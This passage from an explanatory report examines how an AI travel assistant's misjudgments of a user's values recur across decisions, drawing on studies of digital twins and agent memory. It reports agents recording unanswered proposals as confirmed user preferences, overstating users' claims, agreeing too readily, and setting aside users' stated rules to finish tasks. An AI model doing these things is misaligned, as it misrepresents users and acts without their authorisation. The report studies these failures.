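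Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) show how large this confusion can be in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*. They simulated 100 choices among three to ten options. An overestimate common to all the options caused 44% of the total disappointment, and selection caused the rest. Using a standard analysis of the chosen options alone, they attributed all the disappointment to the common overestimate. Using a method that also included the estimates for rejected options, they put its share at 49%. For the woman, this means keeping a record of how the assistant rated the hotels it rejected.

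Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied their method to 5,610 highway projects in California, where the state usually awards the contract to the lowest bidder. The final costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion, or 11%. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 24% of this overrun to bids being too low in general and 67% to selection, with 9% unexplained. The 95% interval for the 24% figure is 0 to 45%, partly because only 131 projects had a single bidder, which allowed the general tendency to be measured without selection. Their model assumes that the errors in different bids are independent. Contractors' bids aren't guesses about anyone's values, so the percentages don't apply to an assistant, but they suggest that selection can outweigh a general bias in real decisions.

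The usual remedy is to trust surprising estimates less. If the true values of hotels have a standard deviation of v around their average, the corrected figure is

average + [v²/(v² + σ²)] × (estimate − average)

With v and σ both $12, the assistant would halve the distance from the average. If the average was $150, it would treat a hotel that looked worth $174 as worth $162. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö calculate that a similar correction would have cut the overrun on the California projects from 11% to about 1% if it used figures known only afterwards, and to about 2% if it used the state engineers' advance cost estimates.

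The correction depends on knowing the average. If the assistant wrongly believed that a typical hotel was worth $170 a night to this woman, the correction would pull every estimate towards $170. This would reduce the effect of independent errors but give more weight to an error that all the estimates share.

Reducing σ avoids this problem. In Nesterak, Kahneman advises people choosing among several options to judge each aspect separately, keeping the judgments as factual and independent as possible. If the assistant's figure for a hotel were the average of four estimates with independent errors of $12, σ would fall to $6, and the expected overestimate of the best of ten would fall from about $18 to about $9. If a very favorable first impression of the hotel influenced all four estimates, their errors would be correlated and averaging would help much less.

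### Errors shared by options and errors shared by decisions

The correlation ρ is between errors in different decisions. Selection bias depends on the correlation between errors in the estimates of different options within one decision. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite Smith and Winkler's result that this bias shrinks as the estimates become more correlated. When the options are equally good and their errors have correlation c, only the part of the error that differs between options affects which one is chosen. This multiplies the expected overestimate from selection by √(1 − c), so with c = 0.75 it is half as large as with independent errors.

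An error that is exactly the same for every option can't change the ranking. If the assistant adds $50 to the value of every hotel in Denver, it still picks the same hotel. But it may send the user to Denver when she should have stayed at home, because staying at home doesn't get the extra $50. An error common to two options also cancels out when they are compared directly. Sibony says in the McKinsey interview that relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. An assistant that asked which of two hotels she would prefer would not have to estimate what either was worth.

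It might seem to follow that a shared error in the value of her time is harmless when the assistant chooses between flights. But this error is the same *per hour*, so it affects long flights more than short ones. Suppose a trip offers three flights, and the assistant adds the fare to the cost of her time:

| Flight | Fare | Total cost at $40 an hour | Total cost at $46 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
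| 3 hours | $300 | $420 | $438 |
| 5 hours | $210 | $410 | $440 |
| 8 hours | $120 | $440 | $488 |

The five-hour flight is best by her own figure. The three-hour flight is best by the assistant's figure, but choosing it would leave her $10 worse off. The same error will favour the faster flight whenever the assistant compares similar fares. An error in how much weight to give something can therefore be the same across decisions and still affect the options within each decision differently.

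The other combinations behave differently:

| | Same in every decision | Varies between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same for every option** | Ranking is unchanged, but she travels too often or too rarely | Ranking is unchanged, and extra trips and missed trips partly offset in her budget |
| **Differs between options** | Favours the same kind of option each time | Favours a different kind of option each time, but usually overrates the winner |

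Correcting the errors that recur in every decision can make the choices worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe a case with ten options whose estimates are fairly precise but two units too high on average, and ten whose estimates are almost right on average but very imprecise. The true values of the first ten also vary more, so the best option is usually among them. Yet the highest estimate more often comes from the second group, because some of its estimates are far too high. Removing both average errors lowers the first group's estimates by two units and barely changes the second group's. The assistant would then choose from the second group even more often, and the true value of its choice would fall by about 0.4 units on average. The same could happen to the woman if the assistant slightly overrated hotels where she had stayed before and knew little about the rest. Correcting the overrating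 would send her more often to unfamiliar hotels that only looked better.

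## How much of the error is shared when models predict individuals

Every figure so far for an assistant's error correlation ρ has been invented. The nearest evidence of its real size comes from studies in which a language model answers questions as a particular person would, and researchers compare its answers with the person's own. Models in these studies make some errors about almost everyone and tend to treat unusual people as more typical than they are. Both patterns could produce shared errors, although none of these studies measured ρ.

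### Errors that models make about almost everyone

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, friends, food and whatever else came up. They also filled in a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values with three questions each, such as how important it is to them to be wealthy or to follow their family's customs. A language model then used the chats to answer the same 57 questions as each participant would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

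The model gave the participant's exact answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Some of its errors had a consistent direction. It tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction (making their own choices and forming their own opinions) and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this pattern came from the model's training data. Their participants averaged 23 years old, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may have included too few people with traditional values, for whom underestimating tradition could matter most.

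The questionnaire was not a perfect standard either. Yun and colleagues showed each participant two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Five of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. For these people, some of the model's apparent error was probably error in the questionnaire.

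Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) also found errors with a common direction in a much larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They tested *digital twins*, language models set up to imitate specific individuals. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects, then asked the twin and the person the same new questions. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and interest in a particular job.

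The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to targeted advertising and to algorithms that screen job applicants. Peng and colleagues call these "ideological biases". They call another distortion "hyper-rationality", because the twins knew more facts and reasoned better than the people they were imitating.

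Such an error can be very large. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used a vaccination scenario that tests whether people object more to causing harm by acting than by doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Digital twins built on five different models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

### How far personal data moves a model from its default

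Peng and colleagues tested whether enough information about a person would correct these errors. They compared their twins with the same model given no information about the person, so that its answers came from the model default. They measured accuracy as 100% minus the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans', which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom.

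| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers scored 62.9%, so most of the accuracy above chance came from the default. The personal data added 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

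The first of the three remaining distortions on Peng and colleagues' list is "insufficient individuation". A twin's answer was on average 17.5% of the scale away from the default answer and 25.2% away from the person's. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second distortion is "stereotyping". The twins' answers were even closer (13.2%) to those of a model given only the person's demographic facts. An assistant that stereotyped in this way would start from a default for the woman's age, income and politics, and its error would depend on how much she differs from people who share those traits. The third is "representation bias". The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

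In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three openly available models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. The models then predicted the same people's answers to 183 other questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' study. Personal data raised the accuracy of one model, a version of Qwen 3, from about 65% to 76%.

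The improvement was also largest on the questions where the default was least useful. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how well this version of Qwen 3 answered them without any personal data. Going from basic demographic facts to the full set of answers added 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 on the easiest third. On the hard questions, the most common answer was often not the person's. Only one of the three models gave answers that were clearly less varied than people's.

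So a model can learn how someone differs from its default, at least about some things. Most of the German questions were about jobs, housing, migration, income and similar matters. Only seven of the test questions, about 4%, were about attitudes, values and personality. Someone's housing is probably easier to work out from her other answers than how much she values an hour of her time. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data contains more information about each person per question than the American data does.

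When the models had all the available answers, they were also more accurate if they read the answers themselves than if they read a written summary. One participant was asked whether she gets annoyed at people who take her attention away, and she chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all". The summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed, not how strongly she had answered. An assistant that read such a summary before every decision would miss the same detail each time.

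### How a default becomes a shared error

A model that stays near a default can appear to know the person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three small open models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and complete a personality questionnaire as each of them. The questionnaire scored openness, roughly an interest in new ideas and experiences, from 1 to 5. GPT-4's openness scores were off by 0.50 on average when it answered one question at a time, compared with 0.68 for guesses drawn at random from the general population's scores. But two of the small models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts.

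This is probably because most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25, so a model that assumed everyone was quite open would be nearly right about most of them. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. An assistant that overestimated someone's openness this much might keep suggesting unfamiliar restaurants to a person who wants to go back to the same one.

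The arithmetic is simple if the assistant takes a weighted average of the person's true value and its default. Let w be the weight on the person's true value, as her behaviour reveals it. Then

estimate = w × (her value) + (1 − w) × (default)

error = (1 − w) × (default − her value)

Suppose the assistant assumes by default that a traveller values an hour at $60, and w is 0.7. For the woman who values an hour at $40, its estimate is 0.7 × $40 + 0.3 × $60 = $46, the figure it has used all along.

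| What an hour is worth to the traveller | Assistant's estimate | Error in every booking |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $46 | +$6 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 |
| $80 | $74 | −$6 |
| $100 | $88 | −$12 |

If an assistant assumes that every traveller values an hour at $60, and that is the true average, its errors average zero across travellers. But it makes the same error about a given traveller on every trip, and the error is largest for those whose value is furthest from $60.

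Leaning towards the average can be rational when an assistant knows little about someone, because it reduces the expected squared error, for the same reason the hotel correction in the previous section did. As the assistant learns more, w should rise towards 1 and the shared error should disappear. That seems to have happened to some extent with the German data, but Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving a model more of someone's posts did not reliably improve its predictions. Even when they gave the models a person's actual personality scores instead of posts, only GPT-4 turned those scores into convincing answers, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism.

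Zhang and Ma report a pattern that fits this account. In their decision tasks, the twins tended to underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones, by more as the scores became more extreme. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any imperfect prediction has the same pattern. Some people's scores are low partly by chance, and even an excellent model of them would guess higher. But in their personality tests, the pattern weakened when the twins had more relevant information about the person, as one would expect if the twins were relying less on a default.

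When a model relies on a default, its errors about the woman are shared to the extent that she differs from the default in the same direction each time. If her preferences were below the default on half of her decisions and above it on the other half, the errors would mostly offset each other. In the extreme case, a model ignores the person and gives everyone the same answer to a given question. Its error is then the default minus the person's answer, so its errors on two questions are correlated exactly as much as people's own answers to those questions are.

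Yun and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how high that correlation could be. They report Cronbach's alpha (α), a statistic that measures how closely people's answers to several questions on one subject agree. With three questions, α corresponds to an average correlation between two answers of about

α / (3 − 2α)

Half of the 19 values had an α of at least 0.72 in the participants' own answers, and an α of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. A model that gave everyone the same answers would therefore have a ρ of about 0.46 for a typical value, and its effective number of decisions could not exceed about two. For stimulation (a desire for novelty and excitement), ρ would be about 0.7. For freedom to form one's own ideas, it would be about 0.07, because the participants' answers to those three questions were barely correlated.

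These figures are probably too high for an assistant in daily use. The three questions for each value are deliberately similar, while real decisions usually involve several values at once. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would raise α. And the models in these studies did use some of what they knew about each person. The figures are also rough because there were only 20 participants. Based on them, though, a ρ well above 0.1 seems plausible for some values if a model relies heavily on its default.

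Defaults matter most for subjects that the person has never mentioned. One of Yun and colleagues' participants, a student, had the impression that when the model had to guess about things he had never discussed, it ranked technology and mathematics high and everything else low. This may not have been a default. He had talked to Day about his schoolwork, so the model may have extended an accurate picture of that part of his life to the rest.

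Another participant never mentioned national security in his chats. The model inferred that he didn't care about it and predicted an answer of 2 out of 6, but he had answered 5. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree that he just doesn't think about it. An assistant that has handled only the woman's work trips might similarly infer that she cares little about her family, and apply this to every invitation she receives. A fluent explanation could also persuade her that the assistant is right, just as the itineraries could influence what she thinks her time is worth.

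### Why none of this gives a value for ρ

The correlations of 0.20 and 0.59 compare people's answers with a model's predictions of those answers, one question at a time. They are easily confused with ρ, which compares a model's errors on different decisions for the same person. A model could predict people poorly and still make errors that cancel out across each person's decisions.

The accuracy figures don't settle the question either, because they ignore the direction of the errors. In an invented example, an assistant makes four decisions for each of two travellers, and every error is one unit in size:

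| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared errors:** first traveller | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| second traveller | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| **Varied errors:** first traveller | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| second traveller | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In both cases, the average size of the errors is 1 and the average error on each decision is zero. A researcher who reported only those two averages could not distinguish an assistant whose errors add up from one whose errors cancel.

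A bias that affects most people is more informative, but it still doesn't measure ρ. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 5, they share a bias of one point, and subtracting one point from each answer corrects both. If the twins answer 3 and 3, the errors are specific to each person. The first answer is one point too high and the second is one point too low, so subtracting one point from each corrects the first and makes the second worse.

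Zhang and Ma tried a correction of the first kind on their twins' answers to a personality questionnaire. They used a sample of people to estimate the twins' average error on each question, then subtracted it from the other answers. This almost eliminated the difference between the twins' and humans' average scores, but it hardly changed how well the twins' answers matched the differences between individuals. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's answer to a question can't change who scores higher than whom.

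The overestimate of self-direction that Yun and colleagues found is therefore one part of each participant's shared error. It is not known how much the model misjudged each participant beyond this, or whether that misjudgment recurred across decisions. Repeating the predictions doesn't reveal this. Di Cursi and colleagues ran theirs several times with the models' randomness set to a minimum and got nearly identical results, but an error that persists across runs could be shared across decisions or specific to one, as with the bias that Hägele and colleagues measured.

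### An experiment that would measure ρ

Measuring ρ requires signed errors for many people, with many decisions for each person. Repeating each decision several times would also separate the decision-specific error from the run-to-run error. The error for person p on decision i in run t is

e = μ + s_p + d_pi + r_pit

Here μ is the average error over everyone, and s_p is person p's average error minus μ. The *shared error* for person p, which earlier sections called s, is now μ + s_p. The last two terms are the decision-specific and run-to-run errors, as before. Since a developer can estimate μ from other users and subtract it, the earlier formula for ρ still applies, with Var(s_p) in place of Var(s).

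Suppose that researchers recruit 200 travellers, give an assistant 50 decisions for each of them, and run each decision five times. The results here are invented, and the errors are in units of $10 an hour. The researchers calculate three variances, each of which contains a different mixture of the components:

| Variance | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs of the same decision | Var(r) | 0.110 |
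| Between one person's decisions, after averaging the runs | Var(d) + Var(r)/5 | 0.272 |
| Between people, after averaging all their decisions | Var(s) + Var(d)/50 + Var(r)/250 | 0.045 |

The first line gives Var(r) = 0.11. Subtracting a fifth of this from the second line gives Var(d) = 0.25. The third line then gives Var(s) = 0.04, so

ρ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.11) = 0.10

Apart from the average error μ, the assistant typically misjudges a traveller by $2 an hour in the same direction on every trip. It is typically off by another $5 an hour because of the particular decision and $3.30 an hour because of the particular run. The shared part is the smallest, but over 100 one-hour bookings it typically adds up to $200, while the other two together come to $60. Averaging 16 runs before each booking would reduce the typical total error only from $209 to $206. An uncorrected μ of just $1 an hour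 would add $100 to every traveller's total.

The number of people limits the precision of such an experiment. With 20 travellers, the same number as Yun and colleagues had participants, it could easily give any value of ρ from about 0.05 to 0.20, even with 50 decisions per traveller. The maximum effective number of decisions could then be anywhere between 5 and 20. With 200 travellers, the range of ρ narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12. More runs per decision would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having too few people to estimate how much s_p varies.

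### Inconsistent people and misleading signs

People don't always give the same answer twice. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test of twins built from the same data, in which the twins' accuracy was 72%. This was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again later, so people's own accuracy was only about 82%.

If researchers ask each traveller about a decision only once, any random variation in her answer stays the same however often they rerun the assistant. This variation therefore looks like decision-specific error and makes ρ too low. If the travellers' own inconsistency accounted for 0.10 of the 0.25 decision-specific variance in the invented case, the assistant's true decision-specific variance would be 0.15, and ρ would be 0.04/0.30, or 0.13.

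To correct for this, the researchers could ask each traveller about every decision on two days. If the variation on the two days is independent, half the variance of the difference between her two answers estimates how inconsistent she is. Asking all the questions on one day could cause the opposite problem, because the researchers would count that day's shift in her answers as part of s_p.

The signs of the errors also need care, because questions about the same value can run in opposite directions. Suppose one question asks how willing the woman is to pay extra for a nonstop flight, and another asks how willing she is to accept a long layover to save money. An assistant that overvalues her time might answer one point too high on the first question and one point too low on the second. If the researchers subtract her answers from the assistant's, they get +1 and −1 and conclude that the errors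 cancel. Both errors favour saving time, so both should count as +1.

Researchers would therefore have to code every decision by the value that each option favours. They should do this before seeing the errors, because someone who chose the signs afterwards could make almost any set of errors look correlated. A decision that involves several values needs a separate code for each. A hotel near the airport might save the woman time but disturb her sleep, so an assistant that wrongly chose it could be overvaluing her time or undervaluing her sleep. The experiment would then produce a different ρ for each value, as the figures from Yun and colleagues' questionnaire suggest it should.

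A first estimate of ρ might not require a new experiment. Peng and colleagues have published their data from 19 studies. Each person took part in seven or eight of them on average and has a twin that answered the same questions. The data can't separate decision-specific error from run-to-run error, but ρ requires only their sum. Someone could code the outcomes by value and check whether the errors about each person tend to favour the same values. The main difficulty is that the studies cover such different subjects that few outcomes may involve the same value. Many outcomes also record what people say about themselves, and an assistant that predicts this correctly could still be wrong about which flight to book.

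## What happens when a misreading is stored, and what correction achieves

An assistant that keeps notes can turn a one-off mistake into a shared error. Suppose its estimates of what an hour is worth to the woman are right on average, with random errors of typically $12. If it makes a fresh estimate for each of 100 one-hour bookings and the errors are independent, the total error is typically $120. If it makes one estimate with the same typical error, writes it in her user profile and reads it before every booking, the total error is typically $1,200.

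The damage depends on how long the note lasts and whether her corrections change it. Researchers have mostly studied this by planting errors in an assistant's notes. These studies show what a wrong note does, but not how often assistants write one on their own.

### How a wrong note gets written

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed conversation histories with no planted errors. In each, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future cold sales pitches. The user agrees in one version and moves on without answering in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

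Two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis, processed these histories with their usual memory systems, each running on two language models. When they kept an unanswered proposal in their notes, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. Turning memory on made them carry out unanswered proposals more often. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the rate rose by 14 percentage points in Hermes-Agent and 11 in OpenJarvis. With DeepSeek-Flash, it rose by 6 and 4 points.

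The travel assistant could make the same mistake. It might offer to book nonstop flights whenever saving an hour costs less than $46, and the woman might reply with a question about her hotel. Her profile could then list the assistant's guess as her stated preference. The 86–100% figure leaves out proposals the agents never stored, so it doesn't measure how often a conversation produces such a note. Permission also differs from a value. As Chen and colleagues point out, someone can dislike sales pitches without having authorised an assistant to reject them.

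They then looked for where each memory system lost the information about whether the user had accepted. The information could disappear when the system wrote the note or when it retrieved notes for a later task. Sometimes the information reached the model, but the model still acted wrongly.

| Memory system | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Wrong action despite the information |
|---|---|---|---|
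| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |
| None (model reads the full history) | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The figures are shares of each system's errors, and most of the remaining errors were wrong actions taken without the information. A better note-taker would help LangMem, but it would do little for a model that reads the whole conversation and still treats silence as agreement. Given the full history, none of the four models tested acted correctly in both versions of a scenario more than 14% of the time.

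Explicitly labeling whether the user had accepted each proposal helped much more. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-Flash got both versions right 7% of the time when given only the text of the proposals, and 73% of the time when also given these labels. So a profile entry such as "assistant suggested $46, no reply" would be much safer than "values an hour at $46".

An assistant can also overstate something the user did say. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had simulated users make a claim in one chat and ask related questions in a new one. The agent could carry the claim over only by saving it in its notes. Across 16 models and two agents (Hermes-Agent again, and OpenClaw), the agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs, and in 25% they dropped any mention that it came from the user. Similarly,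 an assistant could record the woman's offhand answer of $50 as a settled fact about her.

The follow-up answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. Some of that difference could arise because agents save the more persuasive claims, but the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. The newest models relied on claims less often overall, but saving still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

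This experiment studied agents that agree too readily, so many of the saved claims were bad advice that the user sincerely believed. In one example, a user who thinks discarding possessions is always wrong asks for a keep-everything method, and the agent correctly notes this preference. When the same user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent wrongly applies the user's preference to the client and tells the client to catalogue every item.

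### How long a wrong note lasts

Researchers who want to follow a wrong note over time usually have to plant it, so that they know exactly what to look for. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual notes from long conversations containing text and images. They replaced a fact in the assistant's records with a plausible wrong one, carried the altered records through all the later updates, and then asked a question that depended on the fact. For comparison, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts.

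The assistant answered wrongly 45% of the time after the false edit and 2% of the time after the harmless one. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false facts were still in memory. In 97% of the wrong answers, the assistant quoted an altered record as its evidence, so a user who asked for a source would have received that record.

The damage depended on whether anything else in memory contradicted the false fact. Wrong answers rose by 68 points when nothing did, and by 10 when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer. A note about someone's values probably resembles the first case more often. A photograph can show which flower is in it, but the woman's bookings fit several different values of an hour, so they may not contradict a wrong figure.

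In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 144 conversations of 15 turns each, planted one error at turn 3 and followed it for the next 12 turns. The errors concerned the user's preferences, constraints, decisions, plans, personal details or routines. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, played the assistant, and the analysis kept only the cases where the error had entered the stored notes.

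One turn later, the planted error increased the share of ordinary replies that repeated it by 58 percentage points in Qwen and 64 in OLMo. After 12 turns, the increases had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. But even when the error no longer appeared in ordinary replies, it often came out again when the researchers asked about the fact directly. Similarly, a wrong preference about the woman could have no effect on her short flights for a month and then determine the choice of a long one.

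Errors about preferences lasted longest in Qwen, while errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo. This is weak evidence that preference errors are unusually persistent, because the results differed between the two models and there were at most 24 conversations of each kind. Persistence also depended on the design of the memory. Errors gradually disappeared from a single summary that the assistant rewrote after every turn, but when it stored each exchange as a separate entry, the wrong entry remained.

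Fading limits the total effect of a shared error. Suppose a note makes the assistant overvalue an hour by $6, and each booking has a 5% chance of being the last before the note disappears. The note then affects 20 bookings on average, and the total overvaluation is about $120 whether she makes 100 bookings or 1,000. Without fading, the totals would be $600 and $6,000. But accurate notes fade too, so she would have to repeat herself about every 20 bookings.

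### When a deleted rule comes back

A wrong note also affects the evidence the assistant uses for later notes. If it books flights at $46 an hour, its records fill up with flights that someone paying $46 an hour would take. The woman might then correct the figure to $40. If the assistant later re-estimates it from the last 20 bookings, 15 made at $46 and five at $40, it will get $44.50.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that carried out household tasks in a text-based game, shopped on a simulated website and did simple science experiments. Some of the agents drew general rules from records of past attempts and stored those rules. A bad rule could lead to bad attempts, whose records could produce the same rule again, even after someone had deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction*.

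To look for this, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if the agent had derived them from attempts guided by a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. This is only an association, as they acknowledge. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because both the rules used on them and the new rules derived from those attempts would look harmful.

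The researchers have better evidence that storing rules can hurt performance. In four direct comparisons, an agent that worked out guidance for each task and then discarded it did better than one that stored the guidance for later. On the household tasks, one model (Llama-4-Scout) succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For a stronger model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Repeating old errors may not be the main reason, since stored guidance can also be correct but irrelevant to a new task. When the researchers supplied deliberately wrong rules for a different set of 30 tasks, success fell only from 23% to 20%.

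The travel assistant could similarly store what the woman said and booked, and estimate the value of an hour afresh each time it needs one. This would prevent a single bad estimate from staying in her profile, but it wouldn't remove an error that comes from the model default. The assistant would also need to record which bookings it had chosen, so that it didn't count its own choices as evidence about her.

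### Telling the assistant or changing its notes

The most natural way to correct an assistant is to tell it that it's wrong. Mao and colleagues compared this with other kinds of correction, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The simulated user spent two turns on the correction before the follow-up chat began. These are the rates at which later answers on the same subject still relied on the original claim:

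| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete its note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| An instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to change its notes worked about twice as well as taking back the claim. All the differences look small because this model had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. In the uncorrected runs, an estimated half of the follow-up chats went wrong when there was a note, compared with roughly 30% when the agent had saved nothing. Editing the notes brought the overall rate down to about the level of the runs without a note.

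Correction reduced the agents' reliance on the saved claims even though about three quarters of those claims were still in the notes. Perhaps the agents had written the correction next to the original claim, which would be enough to change their later answers. If so, a user who opened her profile after a successful correction might still find the original claim there. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced reliance on the claim even more, but it would presumably reduce reliance on accurate notes too, which the experiment did not measure.

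Xiao and colleagues tested a more thorough repair in Qwen2.5-7B. Two turns after planting an error, they restored the notes, the conversation or both to what they would have been without it. Restoring only the conversation removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, restoring only the notes removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what the woman could achieve, because she would have to find the wrong note and work out what it should have been without the error-free copy the researchers had.

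A corrected note also has to change what the assistant does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that one programmer had given coding agents over about two months of real work, such as requests to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 similar tasks and checked how often the results followed the programmer's preferences.

| What the model had | Preferences followed |
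|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by a standard memory system (Mem0) | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, written out | 54.0% |
| All the rules, written out | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks during the task | 70.1% |

Even when given every rule, the models ignored nearly half of the programmer's preferences. They sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then lost track of it, or treated it as less important than finishing the job. This makes corrections less effective, but it also limits the harm from a wrong note, because the assistant will sometimes ignore that note too.

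Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce system turns a correction into a rule with conditions and exceptions, and where possible into a test that the assistant applies to its own work. They tested it on travel planning with three models and three simulated users. After learning from 30 tasks, the system completed 60 new ones without further corrections and broke at least one of the user's preferences on 12.6–14.5% of them, compared with 37.8–56.5% for the same models without long-term memory. Most of the improvement came from having the rules, since giving the models the relevant rules as plain text lowered the rate to 14.1–17.2%.

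An assistant can easily check an itinerary against a rule like "no departures before 8 a.m.", but it has no such test for whether $46 is too much to pay for an hour, so a correction about that would depend on the assistant's understanding of it. The simulated users also had fixed preferences that the researchers wrote in advance, and real people's corrections are likely to be less consistent.

### Finding the note to correct

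When the woman rejects a flight, the assistant learns that something was wrong but not which of its notes caused the error. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a method called Loci for working this out within a single conversation. For each thing the user might want, Loci identifies which of the assistant's earlier interpretations would have to be wrong.

Suppose the assistant has noted that the woman flies only nonstop, never leaves before 8 a.m. and uses only one airline. She rejects the flight it proposes. Of the flights it had ruled out, ten conflict with exactly one note: seven have a stop, two leave before 8 a.m. and one is with another airline. If exactly one note is wrong, all the notes were equally reliable to begin with, and she is equally likely to want any of the ten flights, then the chance that the nonstop note is wrong is 7/10, compared with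 2/10 for the departure time note and 1/10 for the airline note.

The general method drops the assumption that only one note is wrong. It gives each possible flight x a probability b(x) of being the one she wants, which is lower the more notes the flight conflicts with. The probability that note i is wrong is then

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 if note i rules out flight x, otherwise 0]

The sum includes all the flights except the one she rejected. A flight that conflicts with two notes counts towards both notes' probabilities, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

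The assistant keeps a note if this probability is low, asks her about it if the probability is moderate, and drops it if the probability is high. With cut-offs at 20% and 90%, for example, it would ask whether she really flies only nonstop. Answering a question takes her a little time, but dropping an accurate note could lead to several more questions later.

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on conversations with planted errors. At the highest error rate they tried, it ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. They then tested it on conversations in which a language model made its own mistakes. After a first wrong answer, Loci needed on average 46–79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative to reach the right one.

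The method starts from a rejection, and a small shared error may never cause one. In the earlier example, valuing her time at $46 instead of $40 changed only six of 100 bookings, and she overpaid by at most $5.50 on any of them. This kind of error makes faster flights look slightly better without ruling any flight out, so a single rejection would be little evidence of it. Loci also assumes that she answers its questions correctly, which is doubtful if she shares the assistant's mistake.

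An assistant could instead look for errors in its own notes without waiting for a complaint. MemDoctor, a repair system that Jiang and colleagues built, traces each answer back through the notes behind it. On a benchmark of 1,711 questions, where any mistakes were the assistant's own and not planted, the system corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. When the researchers planted a false fact and didn't tell the assistant that its answer was wrong, it found no error in two thirds of cases. Even when they told it, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the altered record seemed to support the answer.

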